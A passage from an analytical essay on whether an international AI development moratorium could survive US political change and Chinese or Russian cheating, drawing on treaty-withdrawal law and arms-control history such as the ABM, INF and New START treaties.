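In *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), the Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that the growing distance between the parties makes statecraft harder. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he argued that presidents struggle to get support from both parties for treaties and other risky initiatives, the parties draw different lessons from failures, and large policy swings between administrations make it harder to give commitments to allies and adversaries. A former American diplomat wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2020 that "commitments expire at the end of each administration". That is an exaggeration, since most American treaties and alliances survive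 every handover, but a foreign negotiator might understandably act on it.

Foreigners' expectations matter because *p* in the type-shift formula is the rival's estimate. If Beijing thinks an American exit is likely, it will refuse the deal even if the next president would have kept it. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) studied such expectations with an experiment on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read nothing about American politics. A second read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, and a third read that they increasingly dislike each other. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

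British respondents who had read nothing were already pessimistic about whether the United States still kept its commitments, giving an average answer of 3.2 on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher is more favorable. Reading about policy disagreement made people 7 percentage points more likely to deny that the United States would be a reliable future partner, and lowered support for joining future agreements. But it did not significantly change the belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid or keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six answers.

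Myrick offers only weak evidence for the conclusion that polarization damages existing promises less than new ones, which would be bad news for a moratorium because it would be a new promise. Policy disagreement lowered the rating for coming to Britain's aid by 0.13 points and for joining future agreements by 0.18. Only the second estimate was statistically significant, but the two are too close and too imprecise to show that the effects differ. The people surveyed were also ordinary citizens of a close ally. Myrick chose Britain as a hard test and expects larger effects where ties are weaker, but Chinese officials have other sources of information and may have made up their minds long ago.

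*New cross-national survey data* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2026) describes work by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that public polarization undermines foreign trust in the United States whichever party controls the White House or Congress. If they are right, electing a friendlier party would not be enough to restore that trust.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Leeds and her colleagues measured what governments did in the twentieth century, while the surveys measure what foreigners expect in the twenty-first. Foreigners could be too pessimistic. In *Book Talk*, Mattes (2023) still argued, after the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden, that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people assume. She and Leeds had extended their research in a 2022 book. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the book, Leeds said that Brexit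 and some of Trump's changes "may be exceptions", but also that the book discusses how polarization might affect foreign policy and that it would be interesting to see whether the pattern changes.

The main disagreement is whether the constraints that once made democracies reliable still work. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, argues that polarization weakens them. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy when it came from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy when it came from the other party's. Voters who judge this way can't hold a leader to a promise, as McGillivray and Smith's theory requires, because those in the president's party will excuse a broken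 promise and those in the other party would have complained anyway.

The pessimists have the better case about a moratorium. The alliance record shows that promises can survive a change of government, which is a reason to doubt that an American exit is certain. But that record comes from a period with different parties, and governments had much less to gain from breaking those promises than they would from breaking a moratorium.

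### Whether restraint on AI is a party matter

Myrick's British respondents reacted to disagreement over policy, so it matters whether Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI. For several years they mostly didn't. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*, published after the 2024 election, reported that neither party had become identified with regulating AI or with supporting it. The House had set up an AI task force with 12 members from each party. In April 2026, Myrick still listed investment in technological competitiveness among the areas where the two parties cooperate in Congress.

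Each party is divided over AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Trump's circle in 2024 included the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes government intervention in AI, and Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 petition to pause the training of powerful AI systems. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, later signed the petition to prohibit superintelligence. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a Republican budget bill of a provision restricting state AI laws.

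On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centers. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor and a possible candidate for president in 2028, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the following year. Among possible Republican candidates, Vice President JD Vance has neither promised a pause nor ruled one out. None of these positions commits the politician to keeping or abandoning an international moratorium.

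Much of the parties' agreement concerns staying ahead of China, which makes it less reassuring. The Washington Examiner reported that Frank Lucas, a Republican congressman, told a hearing that the leading country in AI would have a decisive economic and geopolitical advantage, and that members of both parties seemed to agree. If both parties want to win, replacing a Republican with a Democrat may not change *p* very much. Either could be tempted to leave a pause when a lead came within reach.

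AI policy can also become partisan quickly once it is associated with one president. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, saying that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. But the government's AI Safety Institute, which the Washington Examiner had thought might not survive, continued under a new name and with a different emphasis.

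Myrick describes a similar process before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Early on, many people in the White House expected moderate Republicans to support a deal. As the Republican presidential primary approached, the issue became partisan, and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse whatever Obama signed. The same could happen to a moratorium. Opinion polls on whether AI should slow down measure support for the idea without naming a president, and Myrick's experiment suggests that some supporters would change their minds if a president from the other party signed the agreement.

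Whether an agreement survives a change of government could depend heavily on which party's president signs it. A Republican president would probably win over many Republican voters who would have opposed the same text from a Democrat. If a Democratic successor then kept it, both parties would share responsibility for the agreement. The first test of whether a successor would keep it would come in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. The midterm elections of November 2026 could not provide that test because they filled seats in Congress and did not change the president.

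### Changes of mind between elections

A type shift can happen without an election. Musk founded his AI company xAI the same month he signed the petition for a pause. Whatever his reasons, the petition was a poor guide to what his company would do. Officials could change similarly within a single administration, for example if advisers who feared AI lost influence to advisers who feared China, or if a president came to believe that the United States was about to win.

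Voters might do little to stop this. Trump campaigned on "America First", which Myrick considers hard to reconcile with military intervention in the Middle East. Yet she reports that a large majority of Republicans supported his war with Iran in 2026. A president who can reverse course on war without losing his party's support could probably do the same on AI.

Even a small risk that a sitting president changes course would reduce the odds of a long pause. If a pause has a 34 percent chance of surviving three elections, an additional 5 percent risk each year would lower its chance of lasting the full twelve years to about 19 percent.

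Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy can help with this problem. A single promise soon goes out of date, but officials who keep meeting can renew it and give each other fresh evidence about their aims. This evidence is weak because private assurances are easy to give, but frequent contact would at least let Chinese officials notice a change in Washington before anyone announced it. That warning could also do harm, because Chinese officials who decided that the United States was about to leave the moratorium would have a reason to leave first.

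## How the United States enters and leaves international agreements

The legal form of an American commitment partly determines how much warning Beijing would get before the United States withdrew. A president can make an international commitment in four main ways. The choice determines how many people in Washington have to agree before the United States joins, but has little effect on how many have to agree before it leaves.

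### Four forms of commitment

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, an overview written for members of Congress in May 2018.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Disputed in law, but in practice the president alone | After the notice period in the text |
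| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, with a law passed by both houses before or after the deal | Usually the president, though scholars dispute this where Congress approved the finished deal | After the notice period in the text |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on the president's own constitutional authority | The president alone | After the notice period in the text |
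| Political commitment | The president | The president alone | The same day |

The middle two are both executive agreements, meaning binding agreements made without the two-thirds vote. They make up the great majority of American agreements.

All the forms except the political commitment bind the United States under international law. A country can leave a binding agreement if the text allows it or if every other party agrees. Most modern agreements have an exit clause, and many require advance notice. If there is no exit clause but the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires 12 months' notice. A serious breach by another party, or a fundamental change of circumstances, can also give a country the right to leave. A government that wanted to leave an AI moratorium could easily point to a changed circumstance, although other countries might not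 accept it as fundamental.

Under international law, too, the president can withdraw the United States from an agreement by signing a notice that follows its exit clause, even if American courts might think that the Senate should have voted. China could not validly argue that the moratorium was still in force because the notice was unconstitutional.

Leaving an agreement does not repeal American law. If Congress had put the limits on training runs into a statute, the statute would probably still bind American companies after the president ended the deal with China. A political commitment without a statute would give China neither this protection nor a notice period.

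### Why presidents can leave treaties alone

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no provision for ending one. In the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. Around 1900 they began to end them alone, and Congress seldom objected. Franklin Roosevelt did this often, and it later became normal practice.

The best-known objection reached the Supreme Court in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). The United States had signed a mutual defense treaty with Taiwan in 1954. When President Jimmy Carter recognized the People's Republic of China, which had demanded an end to the treaty, he gave notice of termination without asking Congress. Senator Barry Goldwater, eight other senators and 16 members of the House sued to stop him.

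They won in the first court, where the judge held that ending a treaty was a shared power. The appeals court reversed him. It gave great weight to the treaty's exit clause, which put no condition on withdrawal, and concluded that the president had the power to use it. Two weeks later the Supreme Court set that decision aside and ordered the case dismissed, without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, which courts should leave to the president and Congress. Justice Powell thought the case had come too early, because the Senate had not passed a resolution opposing Carter. Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because a president may decide which government of China to recognize.

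The Court therefore never decided whether a president may end a treaty alone. In a well-known 1952 opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress. Carter's withdrawal did not test that principle, because Congress had not forbidden it. Congress has since passed laws restricting withdrawal from two treaties, Open Skies and NATO, but no court has ruled on whether such laws bind a president.

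Some lawyers think that presidents exceed their authority when they withdraw from international agreements on their own. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would need as much involvement from Congress as joining it did. He applies the rule even to the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, which Congress never voted to approve. The rule would make an American promise harder to break. But in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out that no court has squarely adopted it, and report that most legal scholars think a president may withdraw without Congress if international law permits the exit.

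President Trump used the power again in January 2026, when he ordered the United States out of 31 United Nations bodies and 35 other organizations (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). The list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said it was considering a lawsuit (Volcovici, *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*, 2026). Nevitt and Patel expect the courts not to intervene. The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the treaty on February 27, 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027 (United Nations, *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)*, 2026).

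A lawsuit might also take too long. When 32 members of the House challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the judge dismissed their case in December 2002, six months after the treaty had lapsed. Even a judge willing to rule against a president might not do so before an AI company resumed training.

### Whether treaties last longer

If presidents can withdraw from any kind of agreement on their own, a foreign government might see the Senate's vote as pointless. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) tests whether the vote matters by comparing treaties with congressional-executive agreements, using 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012.

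Nyarko drew his evidence from *Treaties in Force*, a list published by the State Department. If an agreement appeared in one edition but not the next, he counted it as having ended. He then estimated the chance that an agreement would drop off the list in a given year, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. After accounting for subject, partner country, the president in office and whether different parties controlled the government, he found that treaties were less likely to disappear than executive agreements. Nyarko compares a treaty to a "pinky promise" and concludes that if the United States stopped using treaties, it would lose a way to show how serious it is.

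Nyarko's result contradicts an earlier argument by the law professor Oona Hathaway that a president would usually find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement than a treaty. But the result may be weaker evidence of broken promises than it seems. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was supposed to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States and Taiwan, for example, concluded four food-trade agreements between 1957 and 1967, each replacing the one before. Nyarko's method counts an agreement of this kind as ended when it expires, even though the cooperation continues under the next one.

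Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed end date. They were also more likely to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices. She argues that a short agreement can be the more serious promise in those conditions, because the parties can keep it until it expires and then adjust the terms. A permanent treaty may last because it requires very little of its parties.

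Presidents choose whether a deal becomes a treaty or an executive agreement, which also creates a selection problem. Suppose that half of all deals are popular, with a 5 percent chance of collapsing in a presidential term, and half are controversial, with a 30 percent chance. If presidents send only the popular ones to the Senate, 95 percent of treaties but only 70 percent of executive agreements will survive the term, even if the form has no effect. Nyarko's controls for subject and partner reduce this problem, but they cannot fully account for how much support a deal had.

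A Senate vote could still give China some evidence of whether a moratorium would last. Neither party holds two-thirds of the seats, so a moratorium that passed as a treaty would need votes from the president's opponents, some of whom would probably still be in office under the next president. Their support should make China think an American exit is less likely. But the votes would be weak evidence if the president won them with favors on unrelated matters.

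### Four American exits

The dates below show how much time other countries had to prepare. The two treaties had a notice period of six months, and the Iran deal had no notice period.

| Agreement | Legal form | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Treaty | December 13, 2001 | June 13, 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | None; announced May 8, 2018 | May 8, 2018 |
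| Paris Agreement (2015), first exit | Executive agreement | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Treaty | May 22, 2020 | November 22, 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles, so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to strike first and block the retaliation. It allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Bush said that the danger now came from terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and that the treaty kept him from building a defense against them. He did not base the withdrawal on a Russian breach. The withdrawal followed a change of president as well as a change in the threat. Bill Clinton had also worried about such missiles, but he tried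 to amend the treaty and put off the decision to deploy a defense, whereas Bush had campaigned on building one.

The United States waited out the notice period for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and broke ground on missile silos in Alaska on June 15, 2002, two days after the treaty ended. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never come into force. Russia's larger response came in March 2018, when Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. A country that seems to accept a withdrawal may need time to respond to it.

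In the Iran deal, six powers lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Nobody signed it, and the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment, though some lawyers think a later UN Security Council resolution made parts of it binding. When Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He considered the terms too weak, partly because some of the limits would expire, and he accused Iran of lying about its earlier weapons work. The new president's different opinion of the deal explains the withdrawal better than a breach or a new threat does.

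Trump also didn't need Congress to bring the sanctions back. Congress had let presidents suspend them with waivers that lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* concluded that he could leave the deal on his own and re-impose the sanctions under the same laws. The American side of the deal depended on presidents renewing the waivers, so a president could break it by letting them lapse. A moratorium that required regular presidential renewals would have the same weakness.

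The other five powers stayed in the deal, but many foreign companies stopped trading with Iran rather than face American penalties. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, while the deal allowed only 3.67 percent. Joe Biden wanted to restore the deal, but his negotiations with Iran failed because by then Iran had a larger nuclear program and more reason to doubt another American promise.

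The Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, is the clearest case of policy following elections. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 as an executive agreement, without saying publicly which legal authority he relied on. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement did not allow notice of withdrawal until three years after it came into force, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States left one day after the 2020 election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined after 107 days outside. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, his administration then promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 percent. Trump gave notice again within a week of returning to office. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)*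 (2025) gives the date of the second exit.

Neither a breach nor a change in the climate threat explains these reversals. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* notes that the United States is still the only country to have left. But a government gives up little by staying in the agreement, because it sets its own target. It would give up much more by staying in an AI pause after the other leading power had left, so the other countries' decision to stay in the Paris Agreement is weak evidence that any country would stay in such a pause.

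Nevitt and Patel calculate that a new president in 2029 could return the United States to both the climate convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. They think the Senate's 1992 vote would still count, so the president would not need a new vote.

Open Skies is the only one of the four in which an alleged breach was the main official reason for leaving. The treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. American officials had complained for years that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights near its border with Georgia. The complaints had substance, and the European members shared many of them but still wanted to keep the treaty. Trump chose to leave, which suggests that the decision depended on who was president as well as on the breach. Congress had passed a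 law in 2019 requiring four months' warning before any notice of withdrawal, but the Justice Department argued that the law interfered with the president's authority.

The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty became final 19 days after Trump lost the 2020 election. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs from their treaty flights to Washington. Unsatisfied with their replies, it announced in January 2021 that it would also leave, and it was out by December. Biden had criticized the US withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021, with the Russian violations unresolved, his administration decided not to rejoin.

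The United States stayed in the two treaties through more changes of party in the White House than it did in the other agreements. It left the ABM Treaty after the fourth change and Open Skies after the second, but left the Iran deal and, for the first time, the Paris Agreement after only one. This fits both Nyarko's finding and the selection argument equally well, since the two treaties had broad support in the Senate from the start.

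The United States left all four agreements openly, without pretending to comply, and gave notice where the agreement required it under international law. This gives Beijing reason to worry more about open American withdrawal than about secret cheating.

### Promises that later presidents kept

A list of the agreements the United States has left is misleading without the ones it has kept. The country has belonged to NATO since 1949 and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, under presidents of both parties. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and, under five presidents, worked to destroy its declared stockpile. It missed a 2012 deadline but finished in July 2023. Destroying the weapons was expensive, though the military had little use for them.

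Some agreements have survived for reasons other than their legal form. On January 19, 1981, Jimmy Carter's last full day in office, his government concluded the Algiers Accords, which freed American hostages in Iran and sent many financial claims to a tribunal. These were executive agreements with a hostile government, made by a president who had just lost an election, but Ronald Reagan kept them. Withdrawing would have gained him little, because the hostages were already home and the tribunal gave American companies a way to recover money from Iran.

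The closest American precedent for a moratorium is the halt to nuclear test explosions. The United States conducted its last one in September 1992. The Senate rejected a treaty banning them in 1999, but every president from Clinton to Biden continued the halt, through four changes of party. In October 2025 Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said the plans did not involve nuclear explosions. The halt lasted this long partly because the United States gave up little by stopping. It had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could check its weapons with computers and smaller experiments.

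The gain from leaving, *X* in the exit formula, was low in all three of these cases. Paris shows that a president may leave even when the strategic gain is small, if voters or party allies want it. The agreements that survived therefore offer some hope for a moratorium that both parties support, but they do not show what a president would do when breaking a promise could bring a large lead over China.

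Beijing can judge American promises by the record on Taiwan. In three joint communiqués between 1972 and 1982, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China and, in the last, said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. These are political commitments, and no president has renounced them. Trump questioned the "one China" policy before taking office in 2017 but then told Xi Jinping that he would honor it. The arms sales continued, however, and some later packages were very large. Washington says the promise to reduce them depended on China's peaceful intentions, while Beijing protests new sales as violations. An AI pacing agreement with vague terms could also go unrenounced while the two governments dispute whether it is being kept.

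### How foreign governments read the record

In March 2015, before the nuclear deal was reached, Iranian Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote in a public reply to Senator Tom Cotton's letter that a change of administration did not release a country from its obligations, and that canceling the agreement would violate international law. Three years later Trump canceled it. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, then reminded Iranians that he had told them not to trust America. He had good reason to say so, though he was also defending himself against Iranians who blamed him for allowing the deal.

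In February 2023, China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accused the United States of leaving treaties and organizations whenever this suited its interests, citing the Paris Agreement and the Open Skies Treaty among its examples. The paper is propaganda written to win over other countries, so it is a poor guide to how likely Chinese leaders privately think an American exit is. But it shows that they know the record and could cite its examples in a negotiation.

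Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats strategic credibility, a state's reputation for keeping its word, as a foundation of international leadership in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019). On this view, a country that abandons its agreements also loses influence over states that were never party to them.

UN officials have reacted more mildly. In *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), UN Climate Change head Simon Stiell said that all other nations were moving forward together and that the American withdrawal would harm American jobs and living standards. His statement was partly meant to keep the other members together. A Chinese leader could not be so calm about an American departure from an AI pause, because the United States might benefit from leaving.

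Governments' actions after an American exit may be better evidence than their statements. In May 2002, while the American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was still running, Putin wanted the next nuclear weapons agreement to be a treaty. Bush preferred something less formal, but Putin got his treaty. Nyarko uses this episode to introduce the question of legal form, and quotes the political scientist Lisa Martin, who found that American allies have sometimes asked to turn old executive agreements into treaties as a sign of long-term commitment. These governments evidently thought the Senate's consent was worth having, even though a president could leave a treaty without it. The 2002 treaty allowed either side to leave on three months' notice.

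China has also kept making deals with the United States, but it has been careful about how much it gives up at once. In Trump and Xi's October 2025 trade truce, China suspended its newest export controls on rare earths for one year, and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions for the same period. Either government could quickly restore its measures if the other backed out. China can accept an unreliable partner on those terms, but a pause in AI development would be harder to arrange this way because neither government could quickly recover the lost time.

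## Whether China and Russia can be held to an agreement

China and Russia change leaders less often than the United States, so an agreement would face fewer handovers. But their courts, newspapers and opposition parties do little to expose a broken promise or punish the leader who broke it.

### Leaders who stay

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and in that time the White House has changed parties three times. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Vladimir Putin has dominated Russian politics since the end of 1999, and constitutional changes in 2020 allow him to stay in office until 2036.

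Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has not publicly named a successor. The party's next congress, due in 2027, may not settle the succession. A change of leader could pose a large risk to a moratorium, since Leeds and her colleagues found that nondemocracies were more likely to end alliances early after power passed to a leader with different supporters.

Even so, China could be the steadier partner. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance each year that the Chinese leader leaves office, and a 50 percent chance that the successor abandons the pause. The pause then faces a 4 percent risk each year and has a 61 percent chance of surviving Chinese politics for twelve years. With a 30 percent risk at each of three American elections, it has a 34 percent chance of surviving American politics over the same period. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how rare changes of leader can threaten a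 pause less than frequent ones, even if each change is more dangerous.

A leader who stays in power can still change his mind, and in China few people could stop him. Xi's government defended strict Covid controls for almost three years and then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022.

Secrecy is the greater weakness. In the earlier cheating example, a government gained 6 points by cheating and lost 10 if caught, so inspectors had to catch more than 60 percent of violations to deter cheating. If 3 of those 10 points came from voters, courts and newspapers at home, a government that did not have to fear them would lose only 7, and inspectors would have to catch about 86 percent.

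Open countries also break rules in secret. Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A Senate committee took until 1975 to expose this, but no Chinese body is independent enough to do the same to the party leadership. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who knew of a secret training run would have even more reason to keep quiet.

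### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that China wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up.

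The difference between the legal systems is real, and it would matter most if inspectors had little access. The claim about China's intentions is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg infer those intentions from China's conduct in trade and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, and offer no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement. Their German example, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, mostly shows a failure to punish violations, since by their own account other countries knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to stop it.

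They also argue that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights and engineering talent. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.) But their alternative, denying China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, also depends on knowing where the chips go. They admit that the present controls leak, citing three men charged in Singapore with misrepresenting the destination of AI servers. Better chip tracking would help both their policy and a moratorium.

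*AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a more limited case. It welcomes talks but opposes any binding limit, because one party could leave openly or cheat in secret while the others stayed bound. It cites Japan's exit from the naval treaties as an example of leaving openly and the Soviet biological weapons program as an example of cheating in secret.

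### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan accepted three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships for the three largest navies.

The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors. Governments reported the size of each new ship, and rivals could roughly check these reports because battleships took years to build in large shipyards. This did not prevent all cheating. Japan, for example, declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, though they displaced more than 10,000.

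In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. R Street misdates this, writing that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction. Japan began building the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and put it into service in December 1941, seven years after giving notice. By then Congress had ordered a huge naval expansion.

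It is also doubtful that the treaties mainly helped Japan. For years the United States built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so its budget held it back more than the limits did. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation in Washington, accepted the lower ratio partly because he knew Japan could not win a building race against America. China, with far less computing power than the United States, might accept limits for a similar reason.

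R Street is right that an agreement can leave its members badly prepared when one withdraws. This danger could be worse for AI, because a country that already had the chips might need only months to build a forbidden model, while a battleship took four years to build. The naval limits also pushed competition into ships that the first treaty did not cover, and a cap on training runs could similarly push developers towards post-training.

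### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not require routine inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades. Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it expanded the work through Biopreparat, an organization that hid weapons research behind civilian medicine. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain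 in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

The cheating took about fourteen years to detect, even counting only from when the convention took effect. This supports R Street's warning about secret cheating, but the convention had no inspections, so it is poor evidence about a moratorium that has inspectors. R Street also blames the failure of both treaties on difficult verification, but Japan left openly, and better inspectors would not have kept it in.

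The lack of inspection may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the American program was ending. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but it had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow.

Frontier AI training is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, which can be small and look like a vaccine plant, because it needs a large number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. R Street objects that AI has nothing like naval tonnage and that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, reveals little about its abilities. But the main proposals would limit computing power, which is closer to tonnage. AI would become more like biological weapons in this respect if developers learned to build dangerous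 systems with far fewer chips.

### Russia and two nuclear treaties

Two later treaties with Moscow did have inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared bases and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. Their work ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

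According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty permitted for missiles not meant to be based on land. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, these tests let Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned. An AI developer might similarly divide a large training project into several runs that each stayed under a compute cap.

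The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and the State Department published its finding of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the violation, saying the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports plans to expand American missile deployments in the Philippines, including a launcher that the treaty would have banned.

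The United States took roughly five years to confront Russia about the missile and another six to leave the treaty. In the repeated-game model, punishment begins as soon as someone discovers a breach. The INF case suggests adding several years of argument to the detection lag, during which the cheating country keeps its gains. The treaty's inspections had ended before the reported tests, and they might have missed the missile anyway because they covered only declared sites.

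New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* describes 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year. The two governments also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they had selected, which a satellite cannot do. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, so inspectors could not count those.

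The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. The State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty in January 2023. Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, though his government said it would respect the numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he demanded an end to American support for Ukraine before Russia would return. *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024) reports that Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, but gave Washington no figure in March 2023.

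Russia openly ended verification but claimed to be keeping to the limits, so this was neither secret cheating nor open exit. Russia's claim may have been largely true. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It could not be sure, because its inspectors had not visited a Russian base for almost five years. A critic quoted by RFE/RL thought the United States should have refused to observe the limits until inspections resumed.

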